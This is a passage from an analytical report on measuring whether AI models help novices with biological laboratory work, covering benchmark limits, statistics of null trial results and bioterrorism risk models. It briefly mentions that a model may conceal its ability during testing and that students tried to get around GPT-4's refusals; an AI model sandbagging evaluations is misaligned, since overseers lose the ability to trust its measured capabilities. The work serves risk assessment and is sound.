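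Novices may also fail to spot wrong answers. A model that scores 54% on the VCT gets nearly half the questions wrong, and a novice has little basis for telling which half. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify its output, but checking did not make them reliable judges. When these participants were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. (The internet group did worse, at about 35%.)

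Such errors do more damage in a laboratory than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer affects only one question. A wrong choice at the start of an experiment can ruin everything that follows, and the novice may notice only days later. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to put them together in the correct order. Many participants made a similar mistake in the 2025 cloning task.

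Poor elicitation is another possible cause, and the models' higher scores without human help seem to support it. But participants could have pasted in each question and copied the answer. Those who scored lower than the model may have overruled a correct answer or chosen badly between models that disagreed, rather than prompted the models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring would work less well in the laboratory if the models' advice there was less accurate.

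The last explanation is that experts write benchmark questions, so the questions describe the problem in the right terms and include the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter. Zhang and colleagues' participants were given the expert's question, so the study could not detect this difficulty.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the way a novice would ask for advice, using questions that combine images and text. Models first outperformed experts on these questions in mid-2025, which suggests that informal wording does not by itself remove the models' advantage. But the institute chose the problems and the images, and a real novice might have photographed the wrong thing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did badly on poorly written questions, which suggests that wording did matter in the trial.

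This last explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers could take questions that novices asked during a trial, have experts rewrite them, and give both versions to the same model. If the expert versions produced much better advice, benchmark scores would be overstating how well the model helps novices.

Separating the other three would take a new laboratory trial that kept the AI model the same and changed one thing in each group:

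- Skilled technicians carry out the plans that novices made with AI. If they succeed where the novices fail, hands-on skill is the obstacle.
- An expert tells novices when the model's advice is wrong but does not supply the right answer. Higher success would show that undetected errors had been holding them back.
- Someone experienced with AI puts the novices' problems to the model for them. Higher success would point to poor elicitation.

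More than one of these changes could help, because the explanations are compatible and each may matter more in some tasks than in others. Which explanations matter most would affect how long the gap offers protection, since a shortage of manual skill would probably last longer than bad advice from models.

### The dispute over how much benchmarks count

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biology. Studies comparing AI with the internet had found no clear increase in what people could do. They also argued that getting information is only an early step in the chain leading to biological harm, and they knew of no study that connected access to information with success at later steps. They recommended analysing the whole chain and developing better-controlled experiments, rather than relying on or requiring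 tests with weak foundations. Several of them worked at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, which could have made them more sceptical of risks from AI, but whether their argument is right depends on the studies.

Newer results have made part of that review out of date. Zhang and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute both found that AI had large advantages over the internet on computer-based and written tasks. Peppin and colleagues had said that the early studies did not rule out uplift from more capable models. Their point about the chain has held up better, because the 2025 trial began to connect information with laboratory success but did not establish a large effect or cover obtaining materials or release.

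SecureBio, a benchmark developer, defends its approach in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* by placing evidence on four levels. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by computer-based evaluations, real-world uplift studies, and finally incidents or near-misses. Evidence at higher levels is more convincing, but a decision-maker may have to wait too long for it. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study with enough participants. Once a benchmark exists, evaluators can run it on each new model for much less.

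SecureBio acknowledges many of the critics' objections, including weak elicitation and test answers leaking into the training data. A model may also conceal its ability, and developers may have an incentive to suppress its score on a dangerous topic. Nobody understands well how scores relate to potential harm, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it makes a model useful in practice.

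Uplift studies higher in the hierarchy can also mislead, despite their realistic setting, if their design could not have detected the danger. SecureBio considers very small laboratory studies hardly better than anecdotes, and when it wrote its essay, it regarded only the Active Site trial as large enough. SecureBio also has an interest in this debate, because it builds benchmarks and tests models with them.

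Both sides accept that benchmarks leave out many of the steps needed to cause biological harm, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Peppin and colleagues worry about policies built on tests that may not measure the danger, while SecureBio argues that critics rarely consider the risks of waiting. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a higher benchmark score predicts greater success in the laboratory.

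SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift". The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would identify where a model helped or failed participants in a laboratory trial and match those points with benchmark questions on the same skills. They could then test new models on the questions without repeating the trial.

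This is a promising use of expensive trials, but one trial cannot establish whether laboratory success rises with benchmark scores, or by how much. That would take several trials with models of clearly different ability. Rodriguez and colleagues' work on the 2025 transcripts is an early step.

### Why agreement between benchmarks adds little

GPT-5.5 outscored experts on SecureBio's tests of virology (the VCT), human pathogens and molecular biology. On World Class Biology, which covers very rare expert knowledge, it beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. These four results are not fully independent, because SecureBio developed all four tests and modelled the pathogen and molecular biology tests on the VCT. If this kind of knowledge turns out to be of little use to a novice in the lab, all four tests will have overstated the danger for the same reason.

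Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent tests. A test's error here is the difference between how useful it suggests a model is to novices in the laboratory and how useful the model really is. If n tests are equally precise and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests. With four tests and a correlation of 0.8, a value assumed for illustration, this gives 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2 independent tests (own calculation). Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

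The formula applies to correlated errors. Scores can also be correlated because the benchmarks are accurate, just as two accurate thermometers give similar readings, so correlated scores alone are no reason to distrust the benchmarks. Additional benchmarks can still reveal problems that affect only one of them, such as leaked answers or badly written questions, and they give a firmer estimate of what a model knows. But they do little to show whether that knowledge helps someone do an experiment.

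The same problem affects studies that look separate. Zhang and colleagues' results on the VCT depend on the same questions and answer key as the models' high scores on it, so they don't independently confirm those scores. The UK AI Security Institute's protocols are more independent because the institute set its own task and tried some of the results in a laboratory. Tests that use novices' own questions, or have novices handle materials, are less likely to be wrong in the same way, so they would add more than another set of expert-written questions.

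## What can be concluded when a trial finds no significant effect?

A trial that finds no significant effect has failed to show that AI helps, which is weaker than showing that AI does not help or helps too little to matter. A p-value above 0.05 can occur because AI makes little difference, or because too few people took part for the trial to detect a real difference.

Suppose ten novices attempt a task with AI, ten attempt it without AI, and all 20 fail. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval still includes increases in the success rate of up to 28 percentage points (own calculation). With 35 people in each group and no successes, the interval would just exclude a 10-point increase.

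A decision-maker therefore needs to know how large the effect could still be and whether an effect of that size would be dangerous. Judging the danger requires a harm level, the smallest effect that would call for stricter safeguards.

### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data contradict it. In a superiority test, this claim is that the treatment is no better than the alternative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes Active Site's laboratory trial as a superiority trial, so its null hypothesis was that access to AI does not raise the success rate. A large difference in favour of AI would have contradicted this hypothesis. The small difference the researchers found did not contradict it, but did not prove it either.

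Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the established one. They first set a margin, such as five percentage points fewer recoveries. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least that much, and the researchers need data that reject it. In an equivalence test, they set a margin on each side of zero and must show that the true difference lies between them.

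A rule-out argument about AI needs a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed. The null hypothesis is that AI raises the success rate by at least the harm level, and the developer has to reject it. The test is one-sided because an AI model that makes novices worse at biology is no threat. To pass, the whole confidence interval has to lie below the harm level. With a two-sided 95% interval, a model whose true effect equals the harm level would pass in about 2.5% of trials.

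This reversal changes who benefits from a weak study. If a developer runs a small, noisy superiority trial, the likely result is "no significant effect", which sounds reassuring. In a rule-out test, the same trial would produce a wide interval that reaches the harm level, so the developer would fail to rule out the harm and would have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

The reversal also changes which flaws are dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists several ways AI can reach the control group. Search engines increasingly include AI-generated text, participants may use AI tools after hours, and people who know each other may share what they learned. Each of these makes the groups more alike. Researchers can treat this as a cautious error in a superiority trial, because it makes a false alarm less likely, but in a rule-out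 trial it could hide a dangerous effect.

Dropouts can also obscure a difference between groups. Active Site's main analysis included 25 people who had left early or missed too many sessions, so anyone using it for a rule-out argument should also check the results for regular attenders. Among regular attenders, the success rate on the core sequence was 1.6 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from −11.5 to +8.2 points. The interval for all participants is slightly narrower, from −9.9 to +6.9 points.

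### A rule with three answers

Comparing the interval with the harm level gives one of three answers:

- If the whole interval lies below the level, the trial rules out an effect that large under the conditions it tested.
- If the whole interval lies above the level, the trial shows an effect at least that large.
- If the interval crosses the level, the trial leaves the question open.

This rule does not depend on statistical significance. If the harm level is 10 points, a significant result with an interval from +1 to +4 points is reassuring, because the whole interval is below 10. An interval from −2 to +28 points is not reassuring, even though the result is not significant, because it includes harms well above 10.

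The calculation for Active Site's core sequence starts from four successes among 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five among 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a difference of −1.4 points. Newcombe's method, which suits small counts, first finds an interval for each group's success rate. These run from 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI group and from 2.8% to 14.5% for the internet group. The method then combines the distances from each rate to the ends of its interval:

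- upper limit: −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = +6.9 points
- lower limit: −1.4 − √(3.2² + 7.9²) = −9.9 points

(This is an own recalculation from unrounded figures, and it matches the interval in the researchers' paper.)

Whether this trial, with its nine successes, can rule out a harmful effect depends on the harm level chosen. Suppose that level is a rise of 10 points. This figure is only illustrative, since a real one would have to come from an estimate of risk. The trial rules out a rise that large because the interval stops at 6.9. If the harm level is instead a doubling of the success rate, it remains possible, because the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

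Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval, so there is no contradiction. At the top of the risk-ratio interval, the success rates that best fit the data are about 3.2% and 8.4% (own calculation), a ratio of 2.62 but a difference of only about five points.

The individual tasks often give the opposite result.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 10-point rise | Doubling |
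|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | Ruled out | Open |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | Open | Ruled out |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | Open | Ruled out |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | Open | Open |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | Open | Open |

The differences and intervals come from the paper. The verdicts come from applying the three-way rule to them and to the paper's risk-ratio intervals. For cell culture and the warm-up, "ruled out" means very little, because more than half of the internet group succeeded and no AI model could have doubled that rate. A harm level stated as a multiple is therefore useless for such tasks.

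Evaluators therefore need to fix both the level and the scale before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer could choose a 7-point level for the core sequence and pass, while a critic could choose 6 points and say the trial had ruled nothing out. The researchers had registered the difference between success rates as their main quantity, which is a good reason to use points for this trial. But they also note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so any verdict in the table depends on a level chosen after the results were known.

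It is debatable whether to measure the effect in percentage points or as a multiple. The difference in percentage points is the natural measure of how many more people would succeed. But a dangerous project would probably be much harder than these tasks, with a success rate far below 6.6%, so we can infer little about it from a 10-point rise in the laboratory. A multiple might carry over better, although nobody has shown that it does.

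The choice between percentage points and ratios also affects how many participants a trial needs. If AI has no effect and 6.6% of people in each group succeed, a trial would need roughly 100 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point rise, and roughly 460 per group for the same chance of ruling out a doubling (own calculations). Active Site's researchers report that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. For the core sequence, that claim is defensible if the increase is measured in percentage points, but not if a doubling would count as substantial.

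### How far a weak null result should move beliefs

A non-significant result can be informative even when it leaves the question undecided. By Bayes' rule, how much it should change our beliefs depends on how likely such a result would be if AI had a dangerous effect and how likely it would be if AI had none.

Active Site's researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 on the core sequence. If that effect were real, the trial would have missed it 64% of the time. If the model had no effect, the trial would have found no significant result 95% of the time, given a 5% false-positive rate. Because these two probabilities are fairly close, a non-significant result should only slightly change anyone's view of whether the model has that effect.

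Suppose an official had thought before the trial that there was a 20% chance of an odds ratio of 2 and an 80% chance of no effect. After the non-significant result, the probability of the effect is

(0.20 × 0.64) / (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.128 / 0.888, or about 14%.

The trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. By the same calculation, a non-significant result then lowers the probability of such an effect from 20% to about 7%. With the 90% power the researchers had planned for an effect of about that size, the probability would have fallen to about 3% (all own calculations). Because so few participants finished, the result is much less reassuring than it could have been.

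Power calculations made after a trial have a poor reputation because analysts often use the effect they observed, which only restates the p-value. Active Site's researchers avoided this by calculating the power for effects of a chosen size, though they took the internet group's success rate from the data.

These updates use only the fact that the result was not significant and ignore the counts. Given that nine people finish in total, the chance that exactly four are in the AI group is about 25% if AI has no effect, 11% if the odds ratio is 2 and 4% if it is 3. With these probabilities, the official's 20% falls to about 9% for an odds ratio of 2 and about 4% for an odds ratio of 3 (own calculations). The counts are more reassuring than the lack of significance alone because they show that the AI group did slightly worse. The result could also have been non-significant if the AI group had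 done somewhat better.

Even this calculation is crude, because it allows only two possibilities, no effect or one particular effect, and ignores the results for individual tasks, of which those for cell culture point towards a benefit. The answer also applies only to the models in the trial. An official considering a later model would need further reason to believe that it helps novices no more than the 2025 models did.

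### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) shows how the choice of statistical method can decide whether a result counts as significant. The study involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants answered five research questions covering the process of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, but did no laboratory work.

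The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, which measured the amount of necessary detail, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also counted the people who scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached it on almost every question, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

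OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the cut-off for significance by the number of tests. Its study had five measures, five questions and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all 50, the cut-off would fall from 0.05 to 0.001.

Such a strict cut-off makes real effects easy to miss. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large by the usual convention. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test would detect it about 87% of the time at a cut-off of 0.05 but only about 34% at 0.001 (own calculation). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

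Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected the result. He thought the correction suits researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas this whole study was about one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that groups of 25 are very small and that a non-significant result cannot prove there is no effect.

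Marcus is right that a single question fixed in advance needs no correction for 50 tests. But an uncorrected test can be fully relied on only if the researchers named total accuracy as their main outcome before they saw the data. Otherwise, total accuracy might be the most favourable of several reasonable choices. He recommended a larger study of experts with a single preregistered test, which would remove this doubt.

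Some of his other arguments are weaker. On all five questions, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The comparison treats the questions as independent, but the same people answered all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better researchers, it would probably have led on every question.

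Marcus also noted that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold on one question, compared with one of 25 without it, making them four times as likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33 (own calculation), and he had picked a striking result from five. In percentage points, the interval is about −6 to +31, which is too wide to show danger or support reassurance, so under the three-way rule the issue stays open for a harm level of 10 points.

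A search found no published reply from OpenAI to the criticism of its correction, but OpenAI had already conceded part of the point in its original publication. It wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to limit false positives, while in safety testing a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm. It also said that the study could detect only very large effects and that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

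Those admissions undermine OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". "At most" sets an upper limit on the effect, and an average gain with no significant p-value cannot support such a limit. OpenAI would have needed to show that the top of the confidence interval lay below a level it had already defined as mild. The data better fit its more cautious statement that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find such information.

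Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, judged that neither this study nor RAND's planning exercise should count as conclusive. He noted another weakness in OpenAI's scoring, which gave no credit for correct later steps to a participant who missed an early one. Two people with very different amounts of correct information could therefore receive similar scores. This makes help with the later steps harder to detect, so the average could fail to show a real effect.

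### Error bars for small samples

The choice of formula matters most when a study is small. The textbook error bar relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually makes error bars far too narrow for small, specialised ones with fewer than a few hundred. They recommend Bayesian and conventional alternatives that are also easy to use.

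The failure is most obvious when a model gets every question wrong. If it fails 20 out of 20, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, gives a range from 0 to about 16% (own calculation). A developer who used the textbook formula in a rule-out argument would be claiming that the model could never succeed, which 20 questions cannot prove.

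The same mistake could affect human trials. For Active Site's core sequence, the textbook formula gives an interval of −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points for the difference in success rates (own calculation). That interval would appear to rule out a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate, but Newcombe's interval does not rule it out.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It recommends reporting the size of an effect with a confidence interval, instead of just stating whether the effect is significant, and checking whether other reasonable analyses lead to the same conclusion. It also says that a single study provides evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general. These recommendations fit the three-way rule well.

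The guidelines also set a stricter cut-off of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. This makes sense where researchers are likely to exaggerate, for example in studies of whether AI makes workers more productive. In a superiority trial about danger, it would make a finding of "no significant effect" even more likely. Active Site's trial would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, compared with 36% at the usual cut-off (own approximation). In a rule-out test, by contrast, a stricter cut-off makes it harder for the developer to claim safety. Regulators who adopt the stricter cut-off without specifying which claim researchers have to prove could therefore weaken protection.

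*STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the simpler request that evaluators state what an uplift study does and does not have the statistical power to show. If a developer reported that its trial could have missed a tripling of the success rate, few readers would mistake a null result for proof of safety. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer close observation of novices to formal testing, but such observation cannot put an upper limit on how much AI helps.

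### Pooling the tasks after the fact

Bayesian pooling is one way to learn more from a trial with few successes. In Active Site's pooled analysis, the estimated risk ratio was 1.32 for the core sequence and 1.42 for a "typical" task, both with wide credible intervals.

The method is especially useful for decisions because it can give the probability that the effect exceeds a harm level. If the estimates are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI at least doubles success is about 7% for the core sequence and about 13% for a typical task (own calculations). A policymaker can use those figures more directly than a p-value of 0.76. The researchers argue that their upper limit of about 2.6 for a typical task gives an empirical basis to policy discussions that had relied mainly on theoretical projections.

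That upper limit depends on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. Partial pooling pulls the estimate for each task towards the average, more strongly when there are few data on that task. This reduces the influence of chance but can hide real differences between tasks. With only five tasks, the researchers also had little information about how much the effect varies between tasks, which they needed to predict the effect on a new task.

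The researchers compared four versions of the model, using a score where closer to zero is better. The two that allowed for differences in participants' skill scored about −309 and −311, while the other two scored about −363 and −365. These results strongly support modelling individual skill. But within each pair, pooling the tasks instead of treating them separately changed the score by only about two points, so the comparison provides very little evidence for pooling. The main reason to pool them is the judgement that the tasks are similar enough.

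The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it should count for less than a planned test. A future trial could register the pooled model, its prior assumptions and the harm level before participants begin work. The researchers could then report the probability of exceeding that level as a main result, and critics could dispute the assumptions before anyone knew which conclusion those assumptions would support.

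## How can a test result be converted into an estimate of risk?

A trial can show that AI raises novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points. Whether a 10-point rise would be dangerous depends on facts outside the laboratory, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them the authorities would stop, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Even a very capable AI model would add no risk of a deliberate epidemic if nobody wanted to cause one, but a rise too small for any trial to detect could matter if many people did.

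Developers usually set capability thresholds without converting test results into estimates of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that developers limit what a model can do, which is only a source of risk, whereas the US aviation regulator limits the harm itself. It requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes a framework with "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for giving minimal detail on how the developer works out the probability and severity of harm.

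### A chain of six numbers

The most detailed public attempt to supply the missing step for biology is Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the non-profit research organisation GovAI. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The harm in question is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He estimates expected deaths per year by multiplying six numbers:

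number of people × share able to make a known virus in a laboratory × share not stopped × share who try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

Multiplying all but the last number gives the yearly probability of such an epidemic. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (here called science graduates), and everyone else. He counts only people in each group who could afford the equipment.

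Righetti's numbers come from very different kinds of evidence. He estimated the number of people from degree and wealth statistics, and the likely deaths from the record of natural epidemics. He looked at the success rates of past terrorist plots and other crimes to estimate the share who get past the police and other obstacles. His estimate of the chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive.

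A laboratory trial could inform an estimate of the share of would-be attackers able to make a virus, but it would not measure that share directly. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Under that assumption, about a third of those willing to spend a month would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks and paid people to stay, so it provides little evidence about those who would lose interest or those who would persist for a year.

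### The effect of a 10-point rise

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two tests and nobody added new safeguards in response. In the first, a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who complete the whole process of making a known virus within three months. In the second, a planning study, science graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory.

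Under these assumptions, the number of people who could make a virus without being stopped rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The US government's emergency agency uses a value of about $8.75 million per life. At that value, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year, which is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would be 52,000 a year if AI also helped to discover new viruses.

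Readers can roughly reproduce the probabilities by multiplying his central values. The table shows the values for the scenario, with today's values in brackets where they differ. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Group | People | Able | Not stopped | Try each year, per million | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 40% (20%) | 67% | 0.3 | 0.012 (0.006) |
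| Science graduates | 20 million | 11% (1%) | 26% | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.034 (0.002) |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 1% (0.1%) | 26% | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.010 (0.001) |

The scenario gives about 0.057 attacks a year in total. If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic from an attack is about 1.1%, compared with 0.16% today (own calculations).

Righetti almost certainly mislabels the figures in the column for the share not stopped, describing them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Elsewhere he lists almost the same figures as success rates, and he writes that people with doctorates are better able to get past the obstacles. Under his label, the scenario would give a yearly probability of about 2.7%, well over twice the published result (own calculation). The error is not apparent with today's values, because both readings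 give between 0.16% and 0.18%. Righetti's figure for science graduates also varies, from 26% in the main tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 33% for both groups without doctorates would raise the scenario's probability to 1.4% (own calculation).

Righetti leaves the share not stopped unchanged even though AI helps with planning. He reasons that the few novices who could make a virus today would be unusually capable, and probably good at avoiding detection too. In the scenario, many more ordinary people could do the laboratory work, and he assumes that AI help with planning roughly makes up for their lower ability.

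### Why the product differs from the published result

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations instead of multiplying the central values. Each simulation drew a value for every number from its range, and he reported the median result. The ranges are lopsided, with a long tail of high values, so the median can differ a lot from the average.

Two errors partly cancel out in the estimate of yearly probability. The simple product is too high because several of the central values are closer to the average of their range than to the median. Adding the medians for the three groups gives too low a total because in most simulations at least one group is well above its own median. Righetti's simulated chances of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for all groups together is about 1%.

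The gap is larger for deaths. The simple product for the scenario is about 28,000 a year, while the published figure is 14,000. The central value of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to the average of its range, but the median is about 1 million (own calculations).

The headline figure of 12,000 extra "expected deaths" is the difference between two medians, but an expected value is an average, and rare catastrophic outcomes pull the average up. If the logarithms of the simulated results roughly follow a bell curve, the average increase is nearer 50,000 deaths a year (own calculation). The published figure is therefore a low estimate of the expected loss, even on Righetti's own assumptions.

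### How much of the increase comes from the trial result

The 10-point rise among science graduates accounts for roughly a third of the increase in the scenario. On its own, it would raise the yearly probability from 0.16% to about 0.47% (own calculation). The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double the success rate of people with doctorates, make everyone else ten times as likely to succeed, and make people without doctorates twice as willing to try. These effects are plausible, but the trial that defines the threshold would not measure them.

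With the same central values, each additional percentage point of science graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic (own calculation). Active Site's confidence interval for its core tasks included a rise of up to 6.9 percentage points. If the true rise were that large and carried over to the whole process of making a virus, the yearly probability would go from 0.16% to about 0.38%.

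The interval also included risk ratios up to 2.62. Applied to Righetti's 1% success rate for science graduates, a ratio of 2.62 adds only 1.6 points, and the yearly probability reaches about 0.21% (own calculations). Carrying over percentage points instead of the ratio makes the estimated increase in risk about four times as large. Neither conversion is reliable, because the trial used separate and simplified tasks.

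### Where the spread comes from

The ranges for science graduates show which of the six numbers are most uncertain. The last column gives Righetti's rating of the available evidence.

| Number | Central value today | 90% range | High end ÷ low end | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 million | 10–40 million | 4 | High |
| Share able | 1% | 0.1–4% | 40 | Low |
| Share not stopped | 26% | 10–70% | 7 | Medium |
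| Share who try each year, per million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 100 | Low |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 10–40% | 4 | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million | 100 | High |

If the inputs vary independently, the share who try and the number of deaths in an epidemic each account for about a third of the variance in expected deaths on a logarithmic scale. The share able to make a virus accounts for about a fifth (own calculations), so even a perfect laboratory trial of that ability would leave most of the uncertainty.

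The estimate of how often people would try is the hardest to improve. Righetti derives a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates a year from past plots involving unconventional weapons. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents gives about 0.1 per million. Answers in a survey of experts and forecasters ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03 and gave the survey less weight, partly because he suspected some people had misread the question. Public databases may miss plots that police stopped or plotters abandoned.

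The range for deaths, by contrast, is wide because natural epidemics vary enormously in size, so more research would narrow it only a little.

The range of 10% to 40% for the chance of an epidemic looks too narrow, because Righetti rates the evidence as low and the people he surveyed split into two groups over whether any known virus could cause an epidemic if released.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower: the yearly probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. But they had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Even so, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The subject experts' median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, which would make the extra deaths worth about $18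 billion instead of $100 billion (own calculation).

### What forecasters made of the trial

Another way to link a trial to risk is to ask people how its result would change their forecasts. Parry and colleagues did this for the Forecasting Research Institute with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, all 77 predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

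| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected too much of the novices and far too much of the AI models. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, although they knew the laboratory work best. One possible reason is that experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner.

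However, the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters had the lowest median forecasts and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. The ranking is therefore likely but not certain, and it concerns a single trial with only nine successes. This evidence is not enough to show that policymakers should prefer forecasters to virologists.

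The participants also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again, this time knowing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

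This small change makes sense if most of the risk comes from sources other than novices using AI, such as laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists. The estimates were also much closer together in the second round than in the first. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results and to participants seeing each other's forecasts. Only the trial results are new evidence about the world, so the narrower range may partly reflect participants moving their estimates closer to the group's.

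Parry and colleagues then described an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. This fivefold uplift gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%, roughly double the earlier figure. In Righetti's scenario, ability rises by 10 percentage points instead of 20, but risk increases sevenfold. The absolute increases in risk are closer, at about 0.4 percentage points a year for Parry and colleagues and 0.9 for Righetti. The remaining gap is not surprising, since Righetti's scenario covers the whole process of making a virus, adds help with planning, and counts epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people.

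For actual repeats of the trial, the median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at about 6%, AI would still raise the rate by less than 10 points in 2030. But Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have improved faster than most forecasters expected, so these forecasts could be too low.

### Risk models for other dangers

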